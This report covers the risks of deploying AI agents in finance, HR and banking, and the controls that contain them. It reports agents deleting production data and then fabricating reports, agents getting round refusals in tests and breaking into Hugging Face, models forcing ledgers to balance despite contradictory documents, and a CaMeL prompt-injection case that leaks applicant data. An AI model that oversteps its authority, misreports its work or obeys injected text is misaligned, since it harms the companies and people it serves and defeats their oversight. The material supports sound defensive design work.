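A year earlier, an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted a production database with records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. It then fabricated reports, according to a commentary summarised in TechTarget's *News brief*. A manager who relied on the agent's reports would have missed the deletion, which was visible to anyone who looked at the database.

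Similar reports have continued. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a high count. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the count, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without incident.

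### What this means for a payroll agent

The 8% rate in AISI's tests (10 runs in 122) doesn't show how likely a company's payroll agent is to exceed its authority. AISI's agents had a hacking task, open internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. A payroll agent would normally run on a commercial model with its filters on, have a few payroll tools, and do work that somebody has done successfully every month for years. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

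Tests with safeguards off show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often the finished product would behave that way. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim.

Those guardrails might also do less for a payroll department than for Hugging Face. A filter against cyber misuse screens for attacks, but a payroll agent that exceeded its authority would more likely use the payroll system's normal functions. If one missing timesheet were holding up the pay run, the agent might mark it as approved, and the record would look like any manager's approval. The PocketOS deletion was also a valid request made with a valid token.

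Two findings from the tests do apply to systems such as payroll. Agents sometimes try to get around a refusal, so a company should assume that its payroll agent may use any permission it holds to finish a job, even one meant for another purpose. Agents also seem more likely to overreach when they can't finish the job legitimately. OpenAI identifies hard tasks with no safe exit as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident. A payroll agent therefore needs an acceptable way to fail. If a timesheet is missing, for example, it could leave that employee's pay for a person to handle and complete the rest of the run.

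### How well agents keep books

An agent that never exceeds its authority can still get the accounts wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at 10 invented companies. Each company had accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, frozen at the end of a month. The tasks included matching two sets of records, posting bills and invoices, explaining differences from the budget, and working out expenses the company had incurred but not yet paid. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 marking criteria for each.

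Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5%. The best score on posting bills and invoices, which might seem the easiest work, was 58.6%.

Partial credit overstates how well an agent works alone, because a month's accounts are still wrong if only half the adjustments are right. Benchek and colleagues therefore ran each model eight times on each task and counted fully correct answers. Muse Spark produced at least one fully correct answer in eight attempts on 21.5% of tasks, the highest share of any model. No model was fully correct all eight times on more than 2.6% of tasks, or about four of the 160. For 93 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run.

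These scores probably understate how well an agent would do in an average week of bookkeeping. Benchek and colleagues kept only sets of tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly, and excluded tasks that need a person's help. When it was unclear which rule applied, the models had to make an assumption, whereas a junior accountant could ask. The test was developed by Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts to train and test models, and Ramp, which sells finance software.

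The scores also date from July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Mercor's related benchmark for bankers, consultants and lawyers suggests how fast scores can rise. In January, the best model in *APEX-Agents* (2026) scored 24.0%. By September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed GPT-6 Astra at 67.9%. The second figure apparently covers only the legal tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable. Companies should expect the kinds of error in the accounting results to last longer than the percentages.

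Benchek and colleagues examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models and classified the errors. Faulty reasoning was the main problem in 59% to 79% of the attempts, depending on the model, and misuse of the software was the main problem in none. The agents usually found the right documents and then applied the wrong rule, or worked out a correct figure and later dropped it. Running the models in a setup based on Ramp's own, with safeguards such as checks on every tool request, raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

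In one of these errors, bad judgment had the same effect as exceeding authority. Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as the donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. If the agent was allowed to post releases, a permission check would not have stopped it, because the missing permission was a document from the donor, not a setting in the system.

### Errors that look like finished work

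A bookkeeping error can be harder to notice than a deleted database, because it may look like completed work. In one APEX-Accounting task, Muse Spark had to check a law firm's record of costs the firm had advanced for clients. The model answered that the record and the general ledger both showed a balance of zero, so they reconciled and the ledger needed no adjustment, subject to a review of some records held elsewhere. The two balances matched because both left out $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees, which the firm had wrongly recorded as an ordinary expense instead of as advances.

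A manager who checked only whether the totals agreed would have approved this answer. It also met 11 of 24 criteria and found a minor labelling mistake, which could make a reviewer more likely to trust the rest.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for another kind of hidden error, using sets of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. For each set, the model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents supporting each one, and produce a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. The six included GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These were already behind the strongest models when the study appeared in June 2026, so the score doesn't measure what the best agents can do.

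In a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. These entries pass every check on the totals, and the problem appears when an auditor asks for the invoice behind a payment and finds one for something else. Telling the model more firmly to cite its evidence made almost no difference.

Tumpati and colleagues also found that the balance sheet was right 47.3% of the time when ordinary code added up DeepSeek Chat's entries, but only 6.7% of the time when the model added them up itself. A company can easily avoid many such errors by having an agent propose entries and leaving the arithmetic to its accounting software.

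### HR and IT administration

Bookkeeping scores are weak evidence about an agent that answers questions about parental leave or creates user accounts for new staff, because those jobs need different knowledge. Several newer benchmarks cover administrative work. *StarHarness* (2026) uses three: EnterpriseOps-Gym with 103 IT service workflows (including user management), ITBench with 40 diagnoses of system faults, and AutomationBench with 100 finance workflows across 47 simulated applications. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, which companies use for IT requests, and on ERPNext, which is business management software. Its tasks range from looking up a record to updating several under set conditions.

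EnterpriseOps-Gym and AutomationBench score an agent by inspecting the records it leaves behind, whereas APEX-Accounting marks the agent's final answer. The difference matters in administrative work because an agent may correctly report that it created an account for a new employee without mentioning that it also gave the account access to payroll. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks in customer-management systems, notes more generally that a system can score well on one measure while "silently failing another the metric never inspects". A company testing an HR agent should therefore compare the whole database before and after each task to check that only the right employee's record changed.

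The published accounts of BNY's and Dayos's agents don't supply the missing error rates either.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to set up a new employee, such as creating the record, setting the salary, choosing the tax code and enrolling the person in a pension. Assume it gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. The chance that it gets all 20 steps right is then 0.99^20, or about 82%, so almost one new employee in five would have an error in their record.

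| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps all correct | 20 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To get 99% of 20-step tasks completely right, an agent would need an accuracy of about 99.95% per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. A company would need to check several thousand steps to confirm that an agent meets this standard.

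The formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Some wrong steps don't matter, and an agent may notice an error and correct it. But an early mistake can also make later steps wrong. If the agent records a new employee in the wrong country, the tax code and pension will probably be wrong too, even if it handles both steps correctly for that country. These errors cluster, so fewer employees are affected, but each has more wrong with their record.

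Splitting the work into shorter tasks helps only if something checks the results between tasks. Four agents that take five steps each have the same 82% chance of getting all 20 steps right as one agent that takes all 20.

### Checks and retries

A good check improves these odds. Suppose a program checks every step, catches 90% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent gets one retry. The agent gets 99% of steps right the first time. In another 0.9%, the check catches the error and the retry usually succeeds. About 0.1% of steps remain wrong without anyone noticing. About 99.9% of steps therefore end up right, which raises the chance of completing all 20 correctly from 82% to about 98%.

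If the check catches only 10% of errors, however, the chance rises to just 83%. The improvement depends on how many errors the check can detect, and the errors in the bookkeeping tests were often hard to detect. A rule that debits must equal credits will catch a mistyped amount but not an invoice posted to the wrong month.

Having a second model review the work is a limited safeguard, because models from different developers sometimes make the same mistake. Benchek and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark both took a cost figure from the same wrong source, and that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the company's total. If either model in a pair had reviewed the other's work, it might well have approved the error.

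Retries have a similar limit. They can fix chance errors, such as a misread digit, but not a misunderstanding of the task. Nine models each attempted every APEX-Accounting task eight times, and for 93 of the tasks none of the 72 attempts was fully correct. Even where one attempt in eight succeeds, someone in the finance department has to identify it without an answer key.

An agent can also do harm by retrying an action that has already succeeded. If the connection fails just after it sends a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and sending it again could pay the supplier twice. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the payment system rejects a second request with the same one. The payment system has to provide this check, because an agent that has lost track of the first payment can't be relied on to remember its reference unless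 the software around the agent stores it.

A check can reduce one kind of error and increase another. In a further experiment, Tumpati and colleagues had a program recalculate the balance sheet from the model's own entries and return any differences to the model, which could then revise its work once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three families of models. But some cases contained contradictory documents, such as an invoice whose lines did not add up to its total, and the model was supposed to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. The check made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying these contradictions. Asking them to resolve differences may have led them to make the figures agree even when the documents conflicted.

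A company could create the same problem by telling an agent to retry until the ledger balances. The agent might eventually post an entry for the difference, which satisfies the check and hides the error. Limiting retries and then passing the task to a person prevents this with little extra work. In the example with a 90% check and one retry, the agent would hand over fewer than one step in 10,000. The real number would be higher because an agent that misunderstands a document once will often misunderstand it again, but a person ought to see those cases.

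## Whether limits enforced outside the model contain the damage

A limit that a company enforces outside the model can cap the losses from an agent's errors, whatever causes them. Suppose the payment system refuses to send more than $50,000 a day at the agent's request, and the finance department would notice a fraud within three days. The company then knows the agent can lose at most $150,000, even if it doesn't know how often hostile text succeeds. But such a limit still allows smaller losses, such as a fraudulent payment of $18,400.

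### One payment through seven controls

Suppose an agent has matched the $18,400 invoice to a purchase order and asks the payment system to pay it. The table shows how a well-built system handles that request.

| Control | What happens to the request | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | The system recognises the invoice agent by its own account and records which clerk it is working for. | An unknown program gets in, or the agent's actions pass as the clerk's. |
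| Permission for this task | The clerk asked the agent to pay today's invoices, so it may pay those and nothing else. | The agent buys something nobody asked for. |
| The permitted tool | The agent has a function for paying an invoice but none for editing a supplier's record. | The agent overwrites the supplier's account number. |
| Limits on payee and amount | The system takes the account number from the supplier file and rejects any payment above the invoice total or the daily cap. | The money goes to an account named in an email, or the agent adds a zero. |
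| Approval gate | The clerk sees the proposed payment and accepts or rejects it. | A payment satisfies every rule but is still wrong, and the clerk recognises it. |
| Expiring credential | The agent's permission ends after this payment, or after ten minutes. | The agent pays twice, or a thief uses the credential next week. |
| A log the agent cannot edit | A separate system records the request, the source of each value and the clerk's decision. | The agent, or someone controlling it, hides what happened. |

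The log can't prevent this payment, but it helps the company trace the error and avoid repeating it. Many companies lack such a record. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

All seven controls have to run in software that the agent can't change or avoid. The position of each check also matters, as Surapani and colleagues show with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outsider. Software running alongside the assistant can compare the email with the user's request for a summary and refuse to send it. But if another agent calls the email service directly, the call doesn't pass through that software. A check inside the email service covers every call, but it has only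 a valid credential and an outside address to go on, so it has to block all outside email or let this message through. A company therefore needs checks in both places.

Companies can't yet buy all of this in standard form. In another example from the same review, an agent books a flight for $847 under a limit of $1,500. Existing credentials can identify the agent and cap the amount. But the review found no standard way for a credential to include the user's task, so the payment service can't confirm that the charge is for the flight. It also found no standard way to withdraw the agent's authority if the user cancels halfway through.

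Even a complete system would let some bad payments through. If a genuine supplier bills for 40 pallets and delivers 30, the payee is correct, the amount matches the purchase order and the clerk did ask for the invoice to be paid. The overcharge would be caught only if the clerk knew about the missing pallets.

### Why least privilege is harder for agents

The permissions an agent needs can change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on a software issue. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent still needs to read the issue but no longer needs to write. The company could clear the agent's memory before choosing new permissions, which is safe but loses the work so far. If it keeps the memory, text from outsiders remains there and may influence the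 new choice of permissions.

Controlling only which tools an agent can use is also too broad a limit. An agent that may reset passwords could reset a temporary worker's or the finance director's. Surapani and colleagues would therefore also limit which account each call can affect, how much data comes back, and what the agent can pass on to other agents. They add that a permission may be right for the first step of a task and wrong by the fiftieth, even though the credential hasn't expired.

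Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do a task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Least autonomy

A company could give each agent only the permissions it needs, a rule known as least privilege, and still be exposed to damage. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that this rule overlooks agents that can enable someone else's access, and permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. He proposes a broader rule, least autonomy, which also counts what an agent could cause through other agents.

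An agent that can use the administrative console may be able to give other agents access to sensitive systems. Suppose a company has an access agent that handles requests to join user groups, and a reporting agent that prepares figures for managers. Neither can open the payroll system. The reporting agent needs salary totals, so it files a request to join the payroll group, and the access agent approves it. The reporting agent can now read everyone's salary. A reviewer who checked only which systems the access agent could open would have found nothing wrong with its permissions. The company could prevent this by barring the access agent from approving membership of sensitive groups.

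Ordinary helpdesk permissions in the same console can be dangerous in combination. Suppose an agent can update the recovery email address on a staff account and send a password reset link. Changing the address doesn't open the account, and a reset link normally goes to the account's owner. But if the agent changes the address to an outsider's and then sends the link, the outsider can take over the account. The danger is the same if one agent updates addresses and another sends links, and it is harder to spot because neither agent's list of permissions contains both.

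Parisel's remedy is to map which agents can influence each other, either by exchanging messages or because one writes to a place that another reads. The company then has to authorise each significant link. To decide which links are significant, he measures the distance between two actions on different resources as

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth, in the company's structure, of the smallest unit containing both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. In his example, a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource both belong to the operations division, at depth 1, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. For finance and legal, only the whole company contains both, so *D* is 0 and the distance is 0.875. The example company reviews links of about 0.22 or more and lets no agent span more than 0.5.

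The map is useful for finding an access agent that nobody thought of as powerful. It will also flag many harmless links, because it is based on the assumption that an agent can use every permission of any agent it can influence. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so the distance measure would miss the combination of the recovery address and the reset link, which both affect one account. The company would have to anticipate that combination and write a separate rule against it. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one.

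Surapani and colleagues also identify limiting what an agent can learn by combining sources it is allowed to read separately as the least solved part of authorization. They rated ten kinds of mechanism, and none did this more than partially.

### Permissions for each task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software could work out an agent's permissions from a description of its task. The test used 600 office tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Each permission had a risk score of 1, 2 or 3, and an agent with all 15 had a total score of 31.

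Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions each task needed, then tested it on the other 100. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk score. Adding the model raised this to 84.4%. But in 23% of tasks, the agent then lacked at least one permission it needed, so it would have had to stop or ask for more.

The 84.4% figure is generous because its baseline is an agent with every permission in the company, and because removing a needed permission counts as a gain. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of permissions they needed and reach an average precision of at least 90%, so that few of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. No version met both conditions. At comparable settings, the small model left 21% of tasks short and gave unneeded permissions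 to 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, left 11% short but gave unneeded permissions to 42%.

The full system left an average risk score of about 4.85 per task. Only about 0.53 of that came from permissions the task didn't need, and the remaining 89% came from permissions it did need. Better predictions can't remove that 89%, because an agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them.

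Noyan also tested fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as a rule that removes outside email from an agent that can read the database. Finance was exempt from that rule because its staff write to auditors and suppliers. When Noyan switched the prediction model off, the rules reduced the risk scores of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but didn't reduce finance's. They also blocked 6% to 31% of the three departments' legitimate tasks. Many of these tasks needed only one of the two permissions, so a rule that acts only when an agent tries to use both should block far fewer, but Noyan didn't test one.

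The experiment's 600 tasks included no attacks, so it doesn't show how the system would perform under one. The prediction model reads the task description before the agent reads any emails or files, which protects its predictions from hostile text in them. But if a company automatically turns each support ticket into a task, whoever writes the ticket also writes the description, and can ask for more permissions than the job requires.

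### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, gives an agent some of the protection that parameterised queries give a database. It divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the emails and files but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check the values against the company's rules before every tool call.

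To process the day's invoices for the clerk, the program might read each invoice, find the purchase order, and pay the supplier's account on file if the totals match. The model that wrote the program never saw the hidden text in the $18,400 invoice, so the text can't add a step, just as it couldn't in a fixed workflow. But it can still affect the values that the other model extracts. If the program takes the account number from the invoice, the payment will use the fraudster's number. The company needs a rule that account numbers may come only from the supplier file.

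*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the CaMeL defense as eliminating nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But the protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) by asking a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants in a database. The coordinating agent had a database agent to fetch the records and a messaging agent to send them, and all three used CaMeL. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

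The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs. But the coordinator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

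Peters-Gill and colleagues then compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% would have reassured a company that didn't know about the attack on the applicants' data. The tests used no rules on values, so the rates measure how well the designs stop hostile text from changing an agent's steps, not how well they stop a false account number.

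The separate channels reduced the number of legitimate tasks that agents completed, but the loss shrank as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. A company should still expect to lose some kinds of work entirely. For example, CaMeL requires an agent to plan its steps before it reads a supplier's email, so the agent can't follow a clerk's instruction to do whatever the email asks.

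The design also needs tools with clear functions, such as "pay invoice". A browser agent has only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish paying a supplier from opening a report. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a research system, ceLLMate, that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where the difference is visible. ceLLMate relies on the website's developers to explain what each message does.

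### The approval gate

A person who approves each action can catch errors that no rule anticipates, but there is little direct evidence on how well people review long queues of agents' proposals. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They take this as a sign that people approve too readily, which may be right, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that.

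A reviewer's approval rate does not show how many harmful proposals the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer rejects 70, for an approval rate of 93%. A careful reviewer might reject all 10 harmful proposals and 60 unnecessary ones. A reviewer who rejected 70 at random would stop, on average, fewer than one of the 10 harmful proposals.

A company can test a reviewer by adding false proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. It should do this both early and late in the day, since attention fades. The test needs to be fairly large, because a reviewer who catches all 30 false proposals could still plausibly miss one in ten, by the same rule of thumb that applies to an agent with no recorded errors. If the agent makes 200 proposals a day and 1% are harmful, a reviewer who misses one in ten will approve a harmful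 one about every five working days.

The information shown to reviewers matters as much as the number of proposals they review. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare request to allow an action repeats the confused deputy problem, because the reviewer can't tell whose wishes they are serving. They recommend showing the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced it, and offering choices such as approving once or narrowing the request. A clerk who sees only "Pay $18,400?" has little to go on, but would have a reason to call the supplier if the request also showed that the supplier's account number was changed yesterday because of an email. Surapani and colleagues don't test their argument on reviewers.

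Fewer requests should also help. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a budget for borrowing extra permissions for a limited time, so that it needs a person's approval only when the budget runs out. The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, with a multiplier of 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three properties and 3 for an agent with two, and the software refuses the third outright. The scheme is only a proposal, and a company would have to choose prices without knowing how well they reflect the danger.

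### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores a system's records to an earlier state. It works well for an invoice posted to the wrong month, but it doesn't reverse what people or other systems have already done because of the record.

Restoring yesterday's ledger doesn't bring back a settled payment. It would make things worse, because the books would no longer show that the money had left the bank. The accountant has to keep the entry and record a claim for the money.

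Leaked information is harder to recover than money. If an agent exposes a password, the company can change it, although it can't recall anything an intruder has already read. It can't replace an employee's leaked salary history or disciplinary record. Ending the agent's access doesn't solve the problem either because, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, information stays in an agent's working memory after the permission to read it has expired. Under their scheme, reading private data places restrictions on an agent that last until the company discards the agent's memory.

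If an agent wrongly marks an employee as dismissed, a manager can correct the HR record in a minute. But by then the HR platform may have stopped the employee's pay, cancelled their insurance and closed their email account, and each of these has to be reversed separately. The employee may have received a dismissal letter too. They may accept an apology, or may have lost trust in the company and started looking for another job.

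A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The company can hold a new supplier's payments until the next morning, or keep a dismissal as a draft until a named manager signs it the following day. The delay helps only if somebody checks the action before it takes effect. It offers less protection against leaks, because the agent's host program may already have sent a personnel file to the company that runs the model.

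### The risks that only exclusion removes

Limits on what an agent can send make it less likely to leak a personnel file, but the company can rule out a leak only by never letting the agent read the file. The company can often withhold the file and still get the task done. If a manager wants total salary costs, for example, ordinary code can add up the salaries and give the agent only the total.

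A similar risk remains with payments. As long as an agent can release money, a convincing false invoice may get past every control and cost the company as much as the cap allows. Withholding permission to release payments stops the agent from paying the invoice, but the fraud may still succeed if a clerk believes it.

The case for exclusion is strongest for the power to change other controls, because an agent with that power could remove or loosen any of the limits above. Agents should therefore have no permission to change access rights, approval rules, security settings or logs. They can still read alerts in the same console.

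Permissions may also combine in harmful ways that nobody has thought of, and no list of forbidden pairs can eliminate that risk. Each permission the company withholds reduces the number of possible combinations, but an agent adds none only if it has no access.

Most of these risks justify withholding particular permissions while leaving the rest of the system open, but the company can do that only if the system lets it grant permissions separately. In Noyan's test, a single permission to read the database covered both sensitive and harmless records, and it accounted for 34% of the excess risk that the small model left. An old payroll platform may have only one kind of user, who can see every salary and change every bank account. An agent in a clerk's logged-in browser usually presents the same problem, because it gets all of the clerk's access. In these cases the company must either give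 the agent a user's full access or keep it out.

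## How US banks restricted outside agents and their own

In autumn 2026, some customers of American banks were giving their banking passwords to personal AI assistants like Muse, which Meta had launched in September. An agent that logs in as a person gets all of that person's access. By late October, several of the largest banks had blocked agents from logging in this way, although most still let outside software read account data with the customer's consent. The banks also tightened the limits on their own agents but kept using them.

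### The October announcements

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts on 13 October that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that a spokeswoman confirmed JPMorgan does not allow third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in for them.

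Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion in client assets, said the next day that it was blocking unauthorised agents. Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, later told Bloomberg that neither the brokerage nor the client could control such an agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong.

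Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that a person should authorise a payment before money leaves an account. The bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, according to The Paypers. On 16 October Citigroup said it did not allow third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms.

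Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November the bank may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own. The bank also reserves the right to block particular tools.

| Institution | An outside agent with the customer's password | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | The bank does not allow it. | Reading balances and other data through open banking providers, with no transfers or bill payments |
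| Charles Schwab | The firm blocks it. | Planned connections for looking up balances and research, with no power to move money |
| Bank of America | The bank limits its access to deposits. | Reading balances through authorised connectors |
| Citigroup | The bank does not allow it. | Limited reading through certain open banking providers |
| Wells Fargo | The customer may use it at their own risk. | Reading through the bank's data-sharing service |

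Open banking lets a customer tell a bank to share account data with another company through an interface. The other company doesn't need the password, and the bank decides what the interface can do. Mother Jones reports that Muse itself can analyse a user's spending through Plaid, a company that provides these connections. In the weeks before Dimon spoke, Chase was giving customers new choices about how long sharing lasts. Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes* lists the options as six months, a year or always.

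Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. As IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out, the standard doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab would make its connection read-only by offering tools that look up balances but none that transfer money, so it could add payments later without changing the standard.

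These banks have therefore restricted outside agents without excluding them. An agent with read-only access can still tell a customer that a bill is due or that another account pays more interest. The customer has to make the payment or transfer, much as a clerk enters what a drafting agent proposes.

### What the banks could detect

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that large US banks had found unauthorised agents operating in customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said that some customers had given agents their passwords, against the bank's rules. They also described agents that had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

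Two people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents in customer accounts, but the claim that some agents had exceeded their instructions came only from Axios, so it is less well supported. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents had largely followed their users' instructions. One exception was an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

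Mills's sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson told her that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution, and an agent that does what its user asked may not count as rogue.

Accounts differ on how well banks can recognise an agent. One bank executive told Mills that the executive's bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised one. But a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. The accounts may differ partly because detecting an agent is a different problem from knowing whether the customer authorised it. A bank might notice that software is filling in a form far faster than a person could, but it can't tell from the speed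 whether the customer asked for a $2,000 transfer.

Wurster put Schwab's count of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week for the major agents. That is small for a firm of Schwab's size, and he said the number was not high. The count may understate how often agents tried to get in, because it includes only the attempts that Schwab caught. If an agent passed as a client, Schwab would have recorded an ordinary login.

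Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal to companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. The signal would help a bank recognise agents that use it and send them to a suitable interface. A criminal could leave the signal out, so the bank would still need to detect software disguised as a human customer. A signal that Muse is acting for a customer also would not prove that the customer wanted a particular payment.

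### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Moynihan said he did not want customers telling the bank that an agent had moved money out of their account and that they didn't know why or where it had gone. Dimon said such customers should understand that giving an agent access involves a "liability transfer".

Under a JPMorgan agreement effective from 1 January 2027, a Chase customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, National Law Review reports. Wells Fargo's new terms similarly treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor the agent. Citi has also made customers responsible for agents' mistakes, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). The Blaze expected more banks to change their terms around the new year.

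The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for what their human delegates do, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. A customer who appoints a bookkeeper takes the same kind of risk as one who uses an AI agent. But the bookkeeper gets a separate username, and the customer can limit some users to viewing. An agent that has the customer's own password has neither a separate username nor a view-only limit.

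Wells Fargo's agreement also covers its online service for businesses, so these terms affect companies as well as households. If an accounts clerk lets an assistant log in and pay the $18,400 invoice, and the assistant sends the money to the fraudster's account, Wells Fargo could treat the payment as the company's own instruction. The company might have a good claim against the fraudster, but would need to find them to pursue it.

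JPMorgan refuses agents entry and also sets terms for what they do inside, probably because blocking won't catch all of them and the terms determine who bears the loss from any that get through. A bank that can pass the loss to its customer has less to lose from an agent, so the terms weaken liability as a reason for the block, but the block still protects the customer.

A contract between a bank and its customer can't settle every question of liability, because the agent's developer isn't a party to it. The developer is best placed to make the agent ask before paying and to train it to resist hostile text. The bank can delay a suspicious transfer. The customer chose the agent but can't inspect how it works. If the customer bears the whole loss, the developer and the bank have less reason to prevent it. Bank of America is addressing this by writing liability rules with agent developers, according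 to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

### Tighter limits on the banks' own agents

In November, Reuters reported (via Hindustan Times) that large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their internal agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several banks had set up teams to study how the agents got past their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. No bank had suffered such an incident.

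The article doesn't say which bank took which measure, and most of its sources are unnamed. The table shows how many sources supported each claim.

| What banks were doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
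| Testing or extending controls that keep passwords, activity records and security controls away from agents | Three |
| Restricting agents' credentials and isolating test environments from daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

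Four sources who agree are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they work for different banks or heard the same account. A measure reported by only one source may be common or may be a single bank's practice. One source also said the Hugging Face breach discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

A kill switch disconnects an agent that has malfunctioned or been hijacked. The banks also want it to identify any processes the agent created, since these could keep running after the agent stops. The switch can't reverse a payment that has already settled, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it.

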